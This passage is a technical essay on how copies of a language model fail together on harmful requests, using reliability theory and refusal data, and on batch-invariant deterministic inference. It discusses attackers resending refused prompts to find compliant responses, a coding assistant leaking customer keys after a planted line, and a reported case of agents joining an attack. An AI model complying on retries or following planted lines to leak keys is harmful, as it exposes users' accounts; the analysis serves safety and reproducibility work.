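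*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) describes this difficulty with a function $\theta(x)$, the proportion of programmers' versions that fail on input $x$. For copies of a language model, let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a copy acts harmfully on $x$, over all the conditions in which copies run. Then $\theta(x)$ is 1 if every copy acts harmfully, 0 if none does, and between 0 and 1 if the outcome depends on rounding or sampling. Let $p$ be the average of $\theta$ over all inputs.

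For a fixed input, the model treats two copies as failing independently, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

If two copies each failed with probability $p$, independently of each other, both would fail with probability $p^2$. The actual probability is higher by the variance of $\theta$, the probability that a given input causes a failure. This variance is zero only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure.

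Eckhardt and Lee use two coins to show how a shared condition can produce correlation. Neither coin affects the other, but both are tossed under the same condition. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, so independence would give two tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is $0.5 \times 0.4^2 + 0.5 \times 0.6^2 = 0.26$.

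To get the correlation, score each copy 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The covariance of two scores is $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$ and each score has variance $p(1-p)$, so

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{p(1-p)}$$

For the coins, $\rho$ is $0.01/0.25 = 0.04$. If $\theta$ is always 0 or 1, as in greedy decoding with identical arithmetic in every copy, then $\theta^2 = \theta$, the variance is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$, and $\rho$ is 1.

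Even a small correlation matters when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and the worst inputs make 10% of the programs fail. The average failure rate is about 0.0002. Their numbers imply a correlation of only 0.03, yet two programs fail together about 145 times as often as independent ones would. Keeping a majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion inputs would take 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently.

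### From disagreement to correlation

Experiments can't observe $\theta$ directly, but they can measure $d$, how often two copies disagree on the same input. For a given input, exactly one of the two fails with probability $2\theta(1-\theta)$. The average is

$$d = 2\left(p - E[\theta^2]\right) = 2\left(p(1-p) - \mathrm{Var}(\theta)\right)$$

and dividing by $2p(1-p)$ gives

$$1 - \rho = \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}$$

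The denominator is how often independent copies would disagree. If real copies disagree half as often as that, their correlation is 0.5.

This formula requires only that the two copies have the same average failure rate $p$, so it still works when they share rounding errors and therefore do not fail independently even on a fixed input. Let $b$ be the probability that both fail. Each copy fails alone with probability $p - b$, so $d = 2(p-b)$. The covariance is $b - p^2$, which gives the same formula.

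### Estimates for Llama and three other models

Larsen ran each harmful prompt five times at each temperature, enough for a rough estimate of the correlation between copies. Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.3% of the time. If every other response counts as a failure, the failure rate is $p = 0.207$, and two independent copies would disagree on $2 \times 0.207 \times 0.793 = 32.8\%$ of prompts.

At temperature zero, 98.5% of Llama's responses had the most common label for their prompt. Two responses can disagree only if at least one of them has another label. The probability of this is at most twice the remaining 1.5%, so $d$ is at most 0.030 and

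$$\rho \ge 1 - \frac{0.030}{0.328} \approx 0.91$$

At temperature 1, the share with the most common label was 92.6%. The same steps give a $d$ of at most 0.148 and a correlation of at least 0.55.

The flip rates narrow these bounds, because one odd response out of five makes only four of the ten pairs disagree, and two make at most six. Let $f$ be the share of prompts with more than one label and $m$ the average share of responses without the most common label. Then $d \le 0.2f + m$, which gives these bounds for the four models:

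| Model | $p$ | $d$ at temperature 0, at most | Correlation, at least | $d$ at temperature 1, at most | Correlation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.215 | 0.024 | 0.93 | 0.061 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.207 | 0.025 | 0.92 | 0.121 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.187 | 0.046 | 0.85 | 0.114 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.075 | 0.057 | 0.59 | 0.092 | 0.34 |

The bounds for Qwen 3 are weak partly because it rarely failed. Independent copies with its failure rate would disagree on only 14% of prompts, and the 5.7% disagreement rate is a large share of that. Changes between partial and full compliance also count as disagreements in these bounds, even though both are failures here, so the real correlation could be much higher.

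Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, express Eckhardt and Lee's result as the probability that a second program fails once the first has failed. In terms of $d$, this is

$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first fails}) = 1 - \frac{d}{2p}$$

For Llama, it is at least 94% at temperature zero and 71% at temperature 1. With independent copies it would be 20.7%.

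A second copy would therefore help little as a safeguard. If a harmful response gets through only when both copies fail to refuse, a second copy of Llama would stop at most 6% of the first copy's failures at temperature zero and at most 29% at temperature 1. A copy that failed independently of the first would stop 79%.

A majority vote would add little at temperature zero, because a vote among each prompt's five responses would agree with a single response 98.5% of the time. Voting can also make failures more common. Eckhardt and Lee show that as the number of programs grows, the majority becomes almost certain to fail on any input where $\theta$, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails, is above one half. For example, if 60% of copies would comply with a harmful request, the majority in a large enough vote would almost always comply.

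### How far the estimates can be trusted

Llama's failure rate of 0.207 combines all four temperatures. The rate at temperature zero may differ, but this matters little for the greedy estimate. The narrower bound is 0.92 with $p = 0.207$, and it would be 0.90 with $p = 0.15$ or 0.93 with $p = 0.25$.

Larsen also used Llama 3.1 70B as a judge. By its labels, Llama 3.1 8B refused 83.1% of the time, and a single response matched the most common label 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. With these figures, the simpler lower bound on the correlation is still 0.91 at temperature zero, but falls from 0.55 to 0.31 at temperature 1. The high correlation at temperature zero therefore does not depend on which judge labelled the responses, while the estimate at temperature 1 is much less certain.

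A judge's random errors make copies seem less correlated than they are. Across all temperatures, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave different labels to 0.44% of identical pairs of Llama texts and 3.61% of identical pairs of Qwen 2.5 texts. If it was equally inconsistent on other texts, subtracting these rates from $d$ would raise the greedy correlation estimates to about 0.94 for Llama and 0.97 for Qwen 2.5. Errors that the judge repeats on both copies do not create disagreement but do change $p$.

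Copies could also disagree far less often than Larsen's labels suggest. If copies of Llama disagreed at the 0.16% rate that Kadadekar estimated for other small models, their correlation would be 0.995.

The correlation between copies also depends on the prompts. Requests for copyrighted text make up 112 of Larsen's 876 prompts, and models fully complied with them 45.9% of the time. If that figure covers the same Llama responses as the 70B judge's overall full-compliance rate of 5.9%, these requests account for almost all of the full compliance. Much of the measured disagreement may therefore come from requests for song lyrics and book passages. Copies could be more closely correlated on requests for weapons or malware, and the correlation on jailbreaks might differ from both.

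Ordinary traffic consists mostly of harmless requests. Adding requests on which no copy ever fails reduces $p$ and $d$ in the same proportion. As harmful requests become a tiny share of traffic, the correlation approaches $1 - d/(2p)$, which is at least 0.94 for Llama under greedy decoding. The correlation alone therefore does not measure how common failures are.

Larsen also ran every model on one type of GPU with one version of the software. Copies running on different types of hardware would probably disagree more often, and copies in the same batch would probably disagree less often.

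All these estimates concern copies that work separately. METR, an AI-testing organisation, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on an unsanctioned message board joined one attack. However, these agents communicated, the experiment used several models, and METR did not isolate rounding as a cause.

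### Programs with larger differences

Programs can share failures even when they differ in much more than rounding. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 programs, each produced by a different combination of coding agent, model and programming language. At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Some groups that failed on the same inputs included programs written by different agents and in different languages.

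In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) studied a larger set of programs, written by 14 models in four programming languages. They measured the benefit of a pair by dividing the average failure rate of single programs by the rate at which both programs in a pair fail. Pairs improved reliability by an amount that depended on the task, the language and the generation settings, but correlated failures remained a problem. By the same measure, a pair of Llama copies improves on one copy by a factor of at most 1.07 at temperature zero and 1.41 at temperature 1, compared with 4.8 if the copies failed independently.

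Popov and Littlewood also describe an extension of the model to two populations of programs, $A$ and $B$, developed by different methods:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

If inputs that are hard for one population tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independent programs would. Copies of one model on two types of GPU are also two populations, but they have the same weights, so $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ should be nearly equal for most inputs. Rounding is therefore unlikely to make the covariance negative.

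### Average harm and the first failure

Reducing the correlation between copies does not reduce the expected number of failures, which is $Np$ for $N$ copies that each fail with probability $p$. If rounding leaves $p$ unchanged, it only changes how the failures are spread over the inputs.

Consider 10,000 copies that all receive the same input. In one case the copies are identical and all fail on one input in 1,000. In the other, $\theta$ is 0.001 for every input and each copy fails independently:

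| | Identical copies | Independent copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per input | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one copy fails | 0.1% | 99.995% |
| Chance that more than 30 fail | 0.1% | Less than one in 10 million |
| Chance that all fail | 0.1% | $10^{-30{,}000}$ |

The second row comes from the formula

$$P(\text{at least one fails}) = 1 - (1-\theta)^N = 1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99995$$

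Which case is worse depends on how the damage grows with the number of failures. If each coding assistant can leak only its own customer's keys, independent copies are safer. But if every assistant has access to a master key to all the customers' accounts, the attacker needs only one leak. Independence then raises the chance of a leak from one in 1,000 to near certainty.

Rounding would not produce the second column of this table, because it does not give every input the same small chance of failure. On most inputs one choice scores well above the others, so $\theta$ is 0 or 1. The at-least-one effect applies to near-ties, where most copies might refuse a request while a few comply.

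An attacker can look for those few by sending the same prompt repeatedly. Pooling all temperatures, Larsen calculated that 69% of the prompt-model pairs that ever produced full compliance would do so within five attempts. If every copy computed identical logits under greedy decoding, repeating a refused prompt would get the same refusal, and the attacker would have to change the wording.

### Noise shared within groups

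The number of copies matters much less if many of them share the same rounding errors. Suppose $N$ copies receive one input and fall into $K$ equal groups, and each whole group either fails or does not. If each group fails with probability $\theta$, independently of the others, let $B_k$ be 1 if group $k$ fails and 0 otherwise. The share of copies that fail is the average of the $B_k$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{failing share}) = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Var}(B_k) = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{K}$$

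$N$ does not appear in the result. Adding copies to the existing groups does not make the failing share any more predictable.

For example, 1,000 copies on two types of GPU, in batches of three shapes, might form six groups. If $\theta$ is 0.1, an average of 100 copies fail however the copies are grouped, but the risks differ:

| Groups | Standard deviation of the failing share | Chance that at least one copy fails | Chance that all fail |
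|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 12 points | 47% | One in a million |
| 100 | 3 points | 99.997% | $10^{-100}$ |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | Nearly 100% | $10^{-1{,}000}$ |

Six groups greatly reduce the chance of total failure here, but the smallest possible incident still involves about 167 copies. Groups of unequal size reduce the variance less. If group $k$ contains a share $w_k$ of the copies, the variance is $\theta(1-\theta)\sum_k w_k^2$. With 80% of copies in one group and 10% in each of two others, the sum is 0.66, so the three groups reduce the variance only as much as about 1.5 equal groups would.

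The table also assumes that the groups fail independently. If the model strongly favours complying with an input, $\theta$ is 1 and all the groups fail together, however many there are.

Averaging over all inputs, including those with a clear lead, gives a similar limit. The variance of the failing share among $N$ copies is

$$p(1-p)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

As $N$ grows, only the term with $\rho$ remains. For Llama at temperature zero, where the correlation is at least 0.92, the standard deviation cannot fall below 96% of its value for identical copies. At temperature 1, the limit is 79%.

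### Faults that disappear on retry

Engineers who built fault-tolerant computers in the 1980s were more hopeful about software failures. They distinguished Bohrbugs, which recur every time a program repeats an operation, from Heisenbugs, which disappear on a second attempt. A Heisenbug might depend on the exact timing of two processes or on a buffer that was briefly full. If testing had removed most of the repeatable faults from a mature program, many of the remaining ones would be Heisenbugs, and a backup process could retry the operation.

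A retry works because conditions have changed since the first attempt. Two processors that execute the same instructions in lockstep protect against a broken chip but not against a software fault, because both reach it at the same time. Identical requests in one batch are much like these two processors. A later request in a batch of a different size is more like a retry.

A harmful response that depends on a near-tie between tokens can therefore appear in one run and not the next, like a Heisenbug, while one with a clear lead recurs, like a Bohrbug. Larsen's results suggest that Llama's failures under greedy decoding are mostly repeatable, since when one copy failed, a second also failed at least 94% of the time. Testing might have removed such failures from mature software, but it has not removed them from Llama.

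Retrying also requires detecting the failure. The 1980s designs relied on programs that checked themselves for errors and stopped when they found one, so that the backup could take over. A coding assistant that sends out its customer's keys doesn't stop or report an error, so the software around it treats the task as complete and doesn't retry. A second attempt would not recover the keys anyway.

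## Batch-invariant inference and what it costs

An operator can remove the effect of server load by using kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size. Copies of a model on matching servers then give identical greedy answers to identical prompts. These kernels are slower, because ordinary kernels change the order to keep the GPU's cores busy. With the first batch-invariant kernels, a server took about 60% longer to do the same work. Later methods have reduced the slowdown to less than 20% in some tests.

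### The first batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant versions of the three operations that involve sums. In RMSNorm, one core always adds up a token's whole vector, even when a small batch leaves other cores idle. The lab accepts the slowdown because small batches finish quickly anyway. A kernel could instead split every sum the same way at every batch size, but this would create unnecessary work in large batches.

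For matrix multiplication, the lab compiles one configuration and uses it for all shapes, so the kernel never switches to split-K or to a smaller tensor-core instruction. In the lab's test, this was about 20% slower than cuBLAS. Gond and colleagues measured a much larger loss on one of the matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, where cuBLAS reached 527 trillion operations per second and the lab's kernel reached 194, which is 63% less. They attribute the loss to the kernel not using split-K or newer hardware features. The lab had not optimised its kernel, so part of the loss comes from missing engineering work rather than batch invariance.

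Attention is harder, because a request with a long context needs several cores even when it is alone in its batch. The lab therefore still splits the cached tokens, but into pieces of a fixed size instead of a number of pieces that depends on the free cores. With 1,000 cached tokens, the pieces are:

| Method | Tokens in each piece |
|---|---|
| Four equal pieces (many free cores) | 250, 250, 250, 250 |
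| Two equal pieces (few free cores) | 500, 500 |
| Pieces of fixed size | 256, 256, 256, 232 |

With pieces of 256 tokens, the sums for the 1,000th token always break after tokens 256, 512 and 768. Always cutting the cache into four equal pieces would not be enough, because the breaks would move with the length of the sequence. They would fall after tokens 250, 500 and 750 in a 1,000-token sequence, but after tokens 300, 600 and 900 if the server processed the same token as part of a 1,200-token prompt. The lab also writes new keys and values into the cache before attention starts, so that the kernel never handles cached and new tokens as separate groups.

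With these kernels, all 1,000 of the lab's texts about Feynman were identical. To measure the slowdown, the lab generated 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens with Qwen3-8B on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with a better attention kernel.

### Deterministic modes in SGLang and vLLM

SGLang and vLLM have since added their own modes. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that both modes keep one conservative kernel for each operation. They leave attention unsplit, add up results from several GPUs along a fixed tree, and use a single configuration for mixture-of-experts layers.

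Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode lowered throughput by 24% to 36% when the server worked through a fixed set of requests. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, cites a similar figure of about 34% from SGLang's developers. The mode applies to the whole server, so one request for deterministic output slows all the others. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server produced 845 tokens per second for ten requests and 931 for eleven. When the eleventh request needed deterministic output, the total fell to 415.

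Xin and colleagues tested larger models on four GPUs. Each output token took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long in SGLang's deterministic mode as in the default mode, and 2.83 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's. The largest slowdowns occurred when requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could handle them, so the queue kept growing. Older measurements may overstate the slowdown, because SGLang's deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast in the version Xin and colleagues used as in the version Gond and colleagues tested.

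The modes also do not work for every model. Qin and colleagues repeated their comparison of logits with the deterministic modes switched on, using two attention programs, FlashAttention-3 (FA3) and Triton. For Llama 3.1 8B, every comparison matched in three of the four combinations. In SGLang with Triton, only three of 384 comparisons matched between text that the model had generated and the same text supplied as a prompt. For Gemma 3 4B, no combination was fully deterministic:

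| Difference between the two runs | vLLM, FA3 | vLLM, Triton | SGLang, FA3 | SGLang, Triton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and order of the batch | 65% | 82% | 70% | 86% |
| Division of the prompt into chunks | 0% | 0% | 78% | 78% |
| Text generated by the model or supplied as a prompt | 1% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Prefix computed afresh or taken from the cache | 79% | 93% | 71% | 64% |

(The percentages are the shares of comparisons with bit-identical logits.)

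Qin and colleagues traced some of the mismatches to layers in which each token attends only to nearby tokens. Whether FA3 enforces this limit depends on the longest context in the batch, and enforcing it changes how FA3 groups its additions, so another user's long conversation can still change the rounding. They regard such mismatches as limits of what the modes cover, not necessarily as bugs. Xin and colleagues found no mismatches in either mode with Llama-3.1-70B or Qwen3-30B-A3B.

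### Generating first and verifying afterwards

Gond and colleagues' own method, LLM-42, keeps the fast kernels and corrects the tokens that they change. Suppose a coding assistant's fast kernels produce "I'm sending the keys". The server checks these tokens in a second pass before showing any to the user. If the second pass also produces "I'm" but then produces "checking" instead of "sending", the server keeps "I'm checking", discards the rest and continues from there.

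The verifier always processes the same number of tokens, padding with dummy tokens if necessary, so its kernels add numbers in the same order. It also replaces the cached keys and values with its own, which stops earlier rounding errors from affecting later tokens. Every pass yields at least one new verified token, so the server can't get stuck.

Verification is fairly fast because the server checks many tokens in parallel, as it does when processing a prompt. Checking more tokens at once takes less time per token, but a mismatch then wastes more work. The server had to recompute 6.8% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46.4% when it checked 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together.

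Only requests marked as deterministic go through this check. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 in the default mode. An operator could use the check for safety audits, for example, and leave ordinary traffic as it is.

MarginGate, by Chu and colleagues, verifies only the steps where the top-two gap is below a threshold. For each model, they chose the lowest threshold they tried at which every text in a set of mathematics problems matched the reference:

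| Model | Threshold | Steps verified | Extra time, MarginGate | Extra time, LLM-42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 18.6% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 29.2% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 15.1% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16 | 49.5% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

MarginGate adds more overhead than verifying every token for the reasoning model in the last row. It adds less for the other models, although most of its checks find no flip to correct. When Chu and colleagues corrected only the true flips in Llama-3.1-8B, they needed an average of one correction per text, whereas MarginGate's threshold triggers a check at almost one in five steps.

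MarginGate does not guarantee identical output on new prompts, because its threshold comes from a limited set of tests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest change in any logit during calibration was 0.91, so a threshold of about 1.8 should have caught every flip. Yet 1.7% of the texts still differed from the reference at a threshold of 2.

### Keeping the fast kernels

Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant as long as their settings stay the same. The batch affects the result only through the software that chooses the kernel and its settings. Their system, Detent, analyses this software to find the smallest set of values it must fix to make the choice independent of the batch. For attention in Llama-3.1-70B, the software contains 8,076 values, and fixing three is enough. Detent can still split attention over long contexts into fixed-size pieces.

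Before deployment, Detent searches for the settings that run fastest on the operator's usual traffic. With the standard time limit, this search took 10 to 19 minutes per workload, and the resulting time per output token was 4% to 17% above the default. The settings suit only the traffic they were tuned for. In the worst case, settings tuned for chat made a server take 4.17 times as long on documents of about 8,000 tokens. Retuning can also change the model's answers, because the new settings may change the order in which numbers are added.

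Xin and colleagues also found that determinism stopped a model's answers to mathematics problems from depending on load, without noticeably changing its accuracy. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K at three levels of load. With SGLang's default settings, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Detent gave identical texts at the two higher loads. Its accuracy was within about half a percentage point of that of SGLang's deterministic mode, and average accuracy with the default settings was about the same.

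### Different numbers of GPUs

An operator may run one copy of a model on two GPUs and another on four. Batch-invariant kernels do not by themselves make these copies agree, because the GPUs add up their partial results in different groups. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) introduces tree-based invariant kernels, which keep the same order of addition within and between GPUs. For eight numbers, such a tree could be

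$$\big((a+b)+(c+d)\big)+\big((e+f)+(g+h)\big)$$

One GPU can compute the whole sum, two can each compute half and add the results, or four can each start with one pair. The additions are the same in all three cases, so the rounding is too.

### A formal guarantee

Tests can show that two runs match, but they can't cover every possible batch. Qin and colleagues therefore built Vosti, a server for which they prove determinism. Let $\text{view}_r(T)$ be the sequence of logits and tokens that request $r$ receives during run $T$. If two requests have the same prompt and the same initial sampling state, on servers with the same configuration, the definition requires that

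$$\text{view}_{r_1}(T_1) \preceq \text{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \quad \text{or} \quad \text{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \preceq \text{view}_{r_1}(T_1)$$

where $\preceq$ means "is the beginning of". One run may have produced more text than the other so far, but everything up to that point must match bit for bit.

The proof first shows that scheduling and caching never change the inputs to a request's computation. In particular, every cached key and value equals what the server would get by recomputing it. The proof then shows that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order for a given token, whatever else is in the batch. By induction, two matching requests produce the same logits and the same token at every step.

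The proof took 64,952 lines for 14,043 lines of program. Vosti also passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and both programs' default modes. The proof relies on the compiler and the GPU working as expected. It does not show that the answers are right, since a server that always returned zeros would satisfy the definition.

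### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it keeps identical | Cost | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines kernels | Output at any batch size | 62% more time | Do not cover sums across GPUs |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Output at any batch size, for some models | 24–36% lower throughput, or 1.59–6.34 times the latency per token | Mismatches on Gemma 3 4B |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Output at any batch size, for some models | 2.83–10.3 times the latency per token | Mismatches on Gemma 3 4B |
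| LLM-42 | Output of selected requests | 2% lower throughput with one selected request in eleven | Cost rises with the share of selected requests |
| MarginGate | All texts in its calibration tests | 9–85% more time | No guarantee for new prompts |
| Tree-based invariant kernels | Output at any batch size and on any number of GPUs | – | Do not address different GPU types |
| Detent | Output at any batch size, with fixed settings | 4–17% higher latency per token | Needs tuning for each workload |
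| Vosti | Output for any batch, chunking or cache reuse, with a proof | Slower than SGLang's deterministic mode | Runs on one GPU |

Most of these overhead figures come from the methods' own developers, who used different models, hardware and measures. Xin and colleagues compared three of the methods directly, using Llama-3.1-8B on one H100. Median response time was 3.5% to 5.1% higher than the default with Detent and 39% to 49% higher with SGLang's mode. With LLM-42, it was roughly 20% to 26% higher when only 2% of requests needed determinism. Gond and colleagues had measured a 3% increase with the same share of such requests, at one of the same request rates. The two teams used different versions of the H100 and of SGLang, which may explain the disagreement.

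Under batch-invariant inference, copies can still produce different logits for other reasons, such as running on different types of GPU. If copies run on two types of GPU and in batches of three shapes, batch invariance reduces the number of possible sets of logits from six to two, one for each type of GPU.

It also can't help if a request's result depends on other requests even in exact arithmetic, for example when full experts drop tokens. Xin and colleagues give another example, an 8-bit number format in which the server sets one scale for the whole batch. A large value in one request then changes how the server rounds the numbers in the other requests.

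### The reinforcement-learning motive

Much of the interest in these methods comes from reinforcement learning, where one engine generates answers and another calculates how to adjust the model's weights. The calculation normally assumes the answers came from the model being trained. If the two engines round differently, the answers come, in effect, from a slightly different model.

Developers can correct for this by giving each answer $y$ of $n$ tokens a weight

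$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{train}}$ and $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ are the probabilities that the two engines give to each token. Small differences can add up over a long answer. If the log-probabilities of 1,000 tokens each differ by 0.01, with random signs, the weight is typically off by a factor of about 1.4. If all the differences have the same sign, the factor is about 22,000. If the engines compute identical probabilities, every weight is exactly 1 and no correction is necessary.

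Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems in three ways. When the two engines computed different probabilities and the training didn't correct for the difference, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly with the correction, and also without it when both engines computed identical probabilities.

Xin and colleagues had a similar result with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using a bfloat16 training recipe that earlier work had found unstable. With default kernels, the average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500. With Detent in both engines, it reached 0.843 by step 600, at 1.18 times the cost per token. These experiments show that identical probabilities can prevent a collapse, but the lab's corrected run avoided one without them.

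Reinforcement learning samples deliberately so that the model can try different answers, which is compatible with batch invariance. Gond and colleagues describe how SGLang adds noise to the logits that depends only on the request's seed and input. Reusing a seed then reproduces the answer, and the model can still try other answers with other seeds. However, Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded outputs could change when another request in the batch used greedy decoding.

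DeepSeek (2026) adopted batch-invariant kernels for the two mixture-of-experts models in its *DeepSeek-V4* series. The larger has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, so the approach is feasible for models much larger than the small ones in most of these studies. DeepSeek says it did this for bit-for-bit reproducibility across training and inference. This does not show that its public service always gives identical answers, and other companies that run the published weights may use different kernels.

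### Training the model to widen its gaps

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried changing the model instead of the server. They added a penalty to the usual training loss $L_{\text{CE}}$, which rewards the model for predicting the right token:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \max\big(0,\ m - (z_{(1)} - z_{(2)})\big)$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two highest logits, $m$ is the smallest gap that avoids a penalty, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, which they set to 1. With $m = 1.5$, a gap of 0.2 adds 1.3 to the loss and a gap of 2 adds nothing.

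They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with several values of $m$:

| $m$ | Token flips in about 30,000 steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 197 | 35.94% |
| 0.375 | 177 | 34.65% |
| 0.75 | 139 | 33.51% |
| 1.5 | 128 | 33.06% |

The largest value reduced the share of texts that changed with the batch from 53.8% to 38.1%, but it also lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The smaller values lowered accuracy by 1.3 and 2.4 points, though these losses could be due to chance.

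The penalty made near-ties rarer but did not change the rounding errors, so the remaining flips occurred at about the same gaps as before. The benefit did not carry over from mathematics to programming problems. All the models trained this way had about half a billion parameters or fewer.

The penalty widens the lead of whichever token is already most likely, right or wrong, so copies of the model would behave more alike. Given a harmful request, this training could make more copies comply or more copies refuse, depending on which response was already slightly more likely.

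### Use in production

Deterministic mode is off by default in both vLLM and SGLang, and it is unknown how many operators turn it on. Gond and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that deterministic inference was mostly limited to debugging and verification, and suggested that its overhead might be the reason. They gave no survey or usage data. Detent makes overhead less of a reason to avoid deterministic inference, but it is new and needs tuning for each deployment.

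Even less is known about the commercial services. Anthropic's statement that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs would be true whether its servers used ordinary kernels or ran batch-invariant kernels on several types of chip. Outsiders could once look for variation by sending the same prompt repeatedly at temperature zero, but many of the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer allow this.

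## Whether to keep the variation or replace it

Batch-invariant kernels let engineers repeat a model's behaviour exactly, but they remove the small protection that rounding differences give against joint failures. An operator can have both variation and exact repetition by fixing the arithmetic and then adding randomness on purpose. This answers the objection of some researchers, who think the loss outweighs the gain because they see variation as essential to how language models work.

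### The case for variability

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against deterministic inference. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and they believe that looking at only one response hides the model's uncertainty, abilities and failures. They claim that determinism rewards memorised benchmark answers, suppresses abilities that show up only over several attempts, reduces many lines of reasoning to one, and makes models look safer than they are.

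Their experiments compare one greedy response with several sampled ones, typically at a temperature of 0.7:

| Measure | Model | Greedy | Sampled | How the samples count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on reworded questions, relative to the original wording | GPT-4o | 75–84% | 87–93% | Majority vote of ten |
| Reasoning problems solved | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 67% | 82% | Solved if any of 16 is right |
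| Harmful requests answered | Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% | Harmful if any of eight is |
| Harmful requests answered | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | Harmful if any of eight is |

In the last three rows, sampling has more chances than greedy decoding to produce a harmful response. For Llama, the 32% could be requests that each got one harmful response in eight. Only 4% of single samples would then be harmful, compared with 6% under greedy decoding. The table therefore shows what a persistent attacker might get, but not whether one sampled response is more likely to be harmful than one greedy response.

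Some of these numbers are also probably not measurements. Joshi and colleagues refer to "simulated values" in the caption of their reasoning results and to "our simulations" in the caption of their safety results. They label another figure, which shows accuracy with more samples, as a placeholder.

Their main safety argument does not depend on the data. If a model gives a harmful response 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 independent samples is harmful is about 15%. If the greedy response to the same prompt is harmless, a greedy test misses this risk.

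### Why this does not justify rounding noise

All of these comparisons concern deliberate sampling. Greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels are separate choices, although Joshi and colleagues equate greedy decoding with the determinism that the kernels provide. The kernels determine how the server computes the logits, and the decoding method determines how it picks a token from them, so a server can use batch-invariant kernels and still sample.

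Rounding could not provide the variety they want anyway, because it rarely changes which token is chosen unless the top tokens are nearly tied. If a harmful token has a probability of 1% and another token has the remaining 99%, their logits differ by $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$, which is normally far too much for rounding to reverse.

Joshi and colleagues want variation to reflect the model's own uncertainty, not "uncontrolled numeric noise". They recommend fixed random seeds for evaluations, and accept that regression tests, forensic analysis and some reinforcement learning need exact determinism. Their paper therefore supports sampling but gives no reason to keep the rounding differences.

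Their point that determinism makes attacks reliable does bear on joint failure. Once someone finds a prompt that works, it will work every time. Rounding noise makes an attack less reliable only if the attack leaves the model near a tie between tokens.

### Replaying a harmful response

The case for removing the noise is strongest after a failure. Suppose a coding assistant sends out a customer's keys while the server is processing its request alone. An engineer then reruns the saved context in a batch of 32. If "Sending" led "Checking" by only 0.08, as in the earlier example, the assistant may now write "Checking" and ask the user first. If so, the engineer can't reproduce the failure to study it.

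With batch-invariant kernels, the engineer can reproduce the leak from the saved context and the server's configuration, without the record of the batch at every step that ordinary kernels would require. The engineer can then remove the planted line or change the system instruction, and see whether the leak stops. If the two tokens were almost equally likely, though, almost any edit might stop it, so the engineer should also check that the edit has made "Checking" clearly more likely than the other token.

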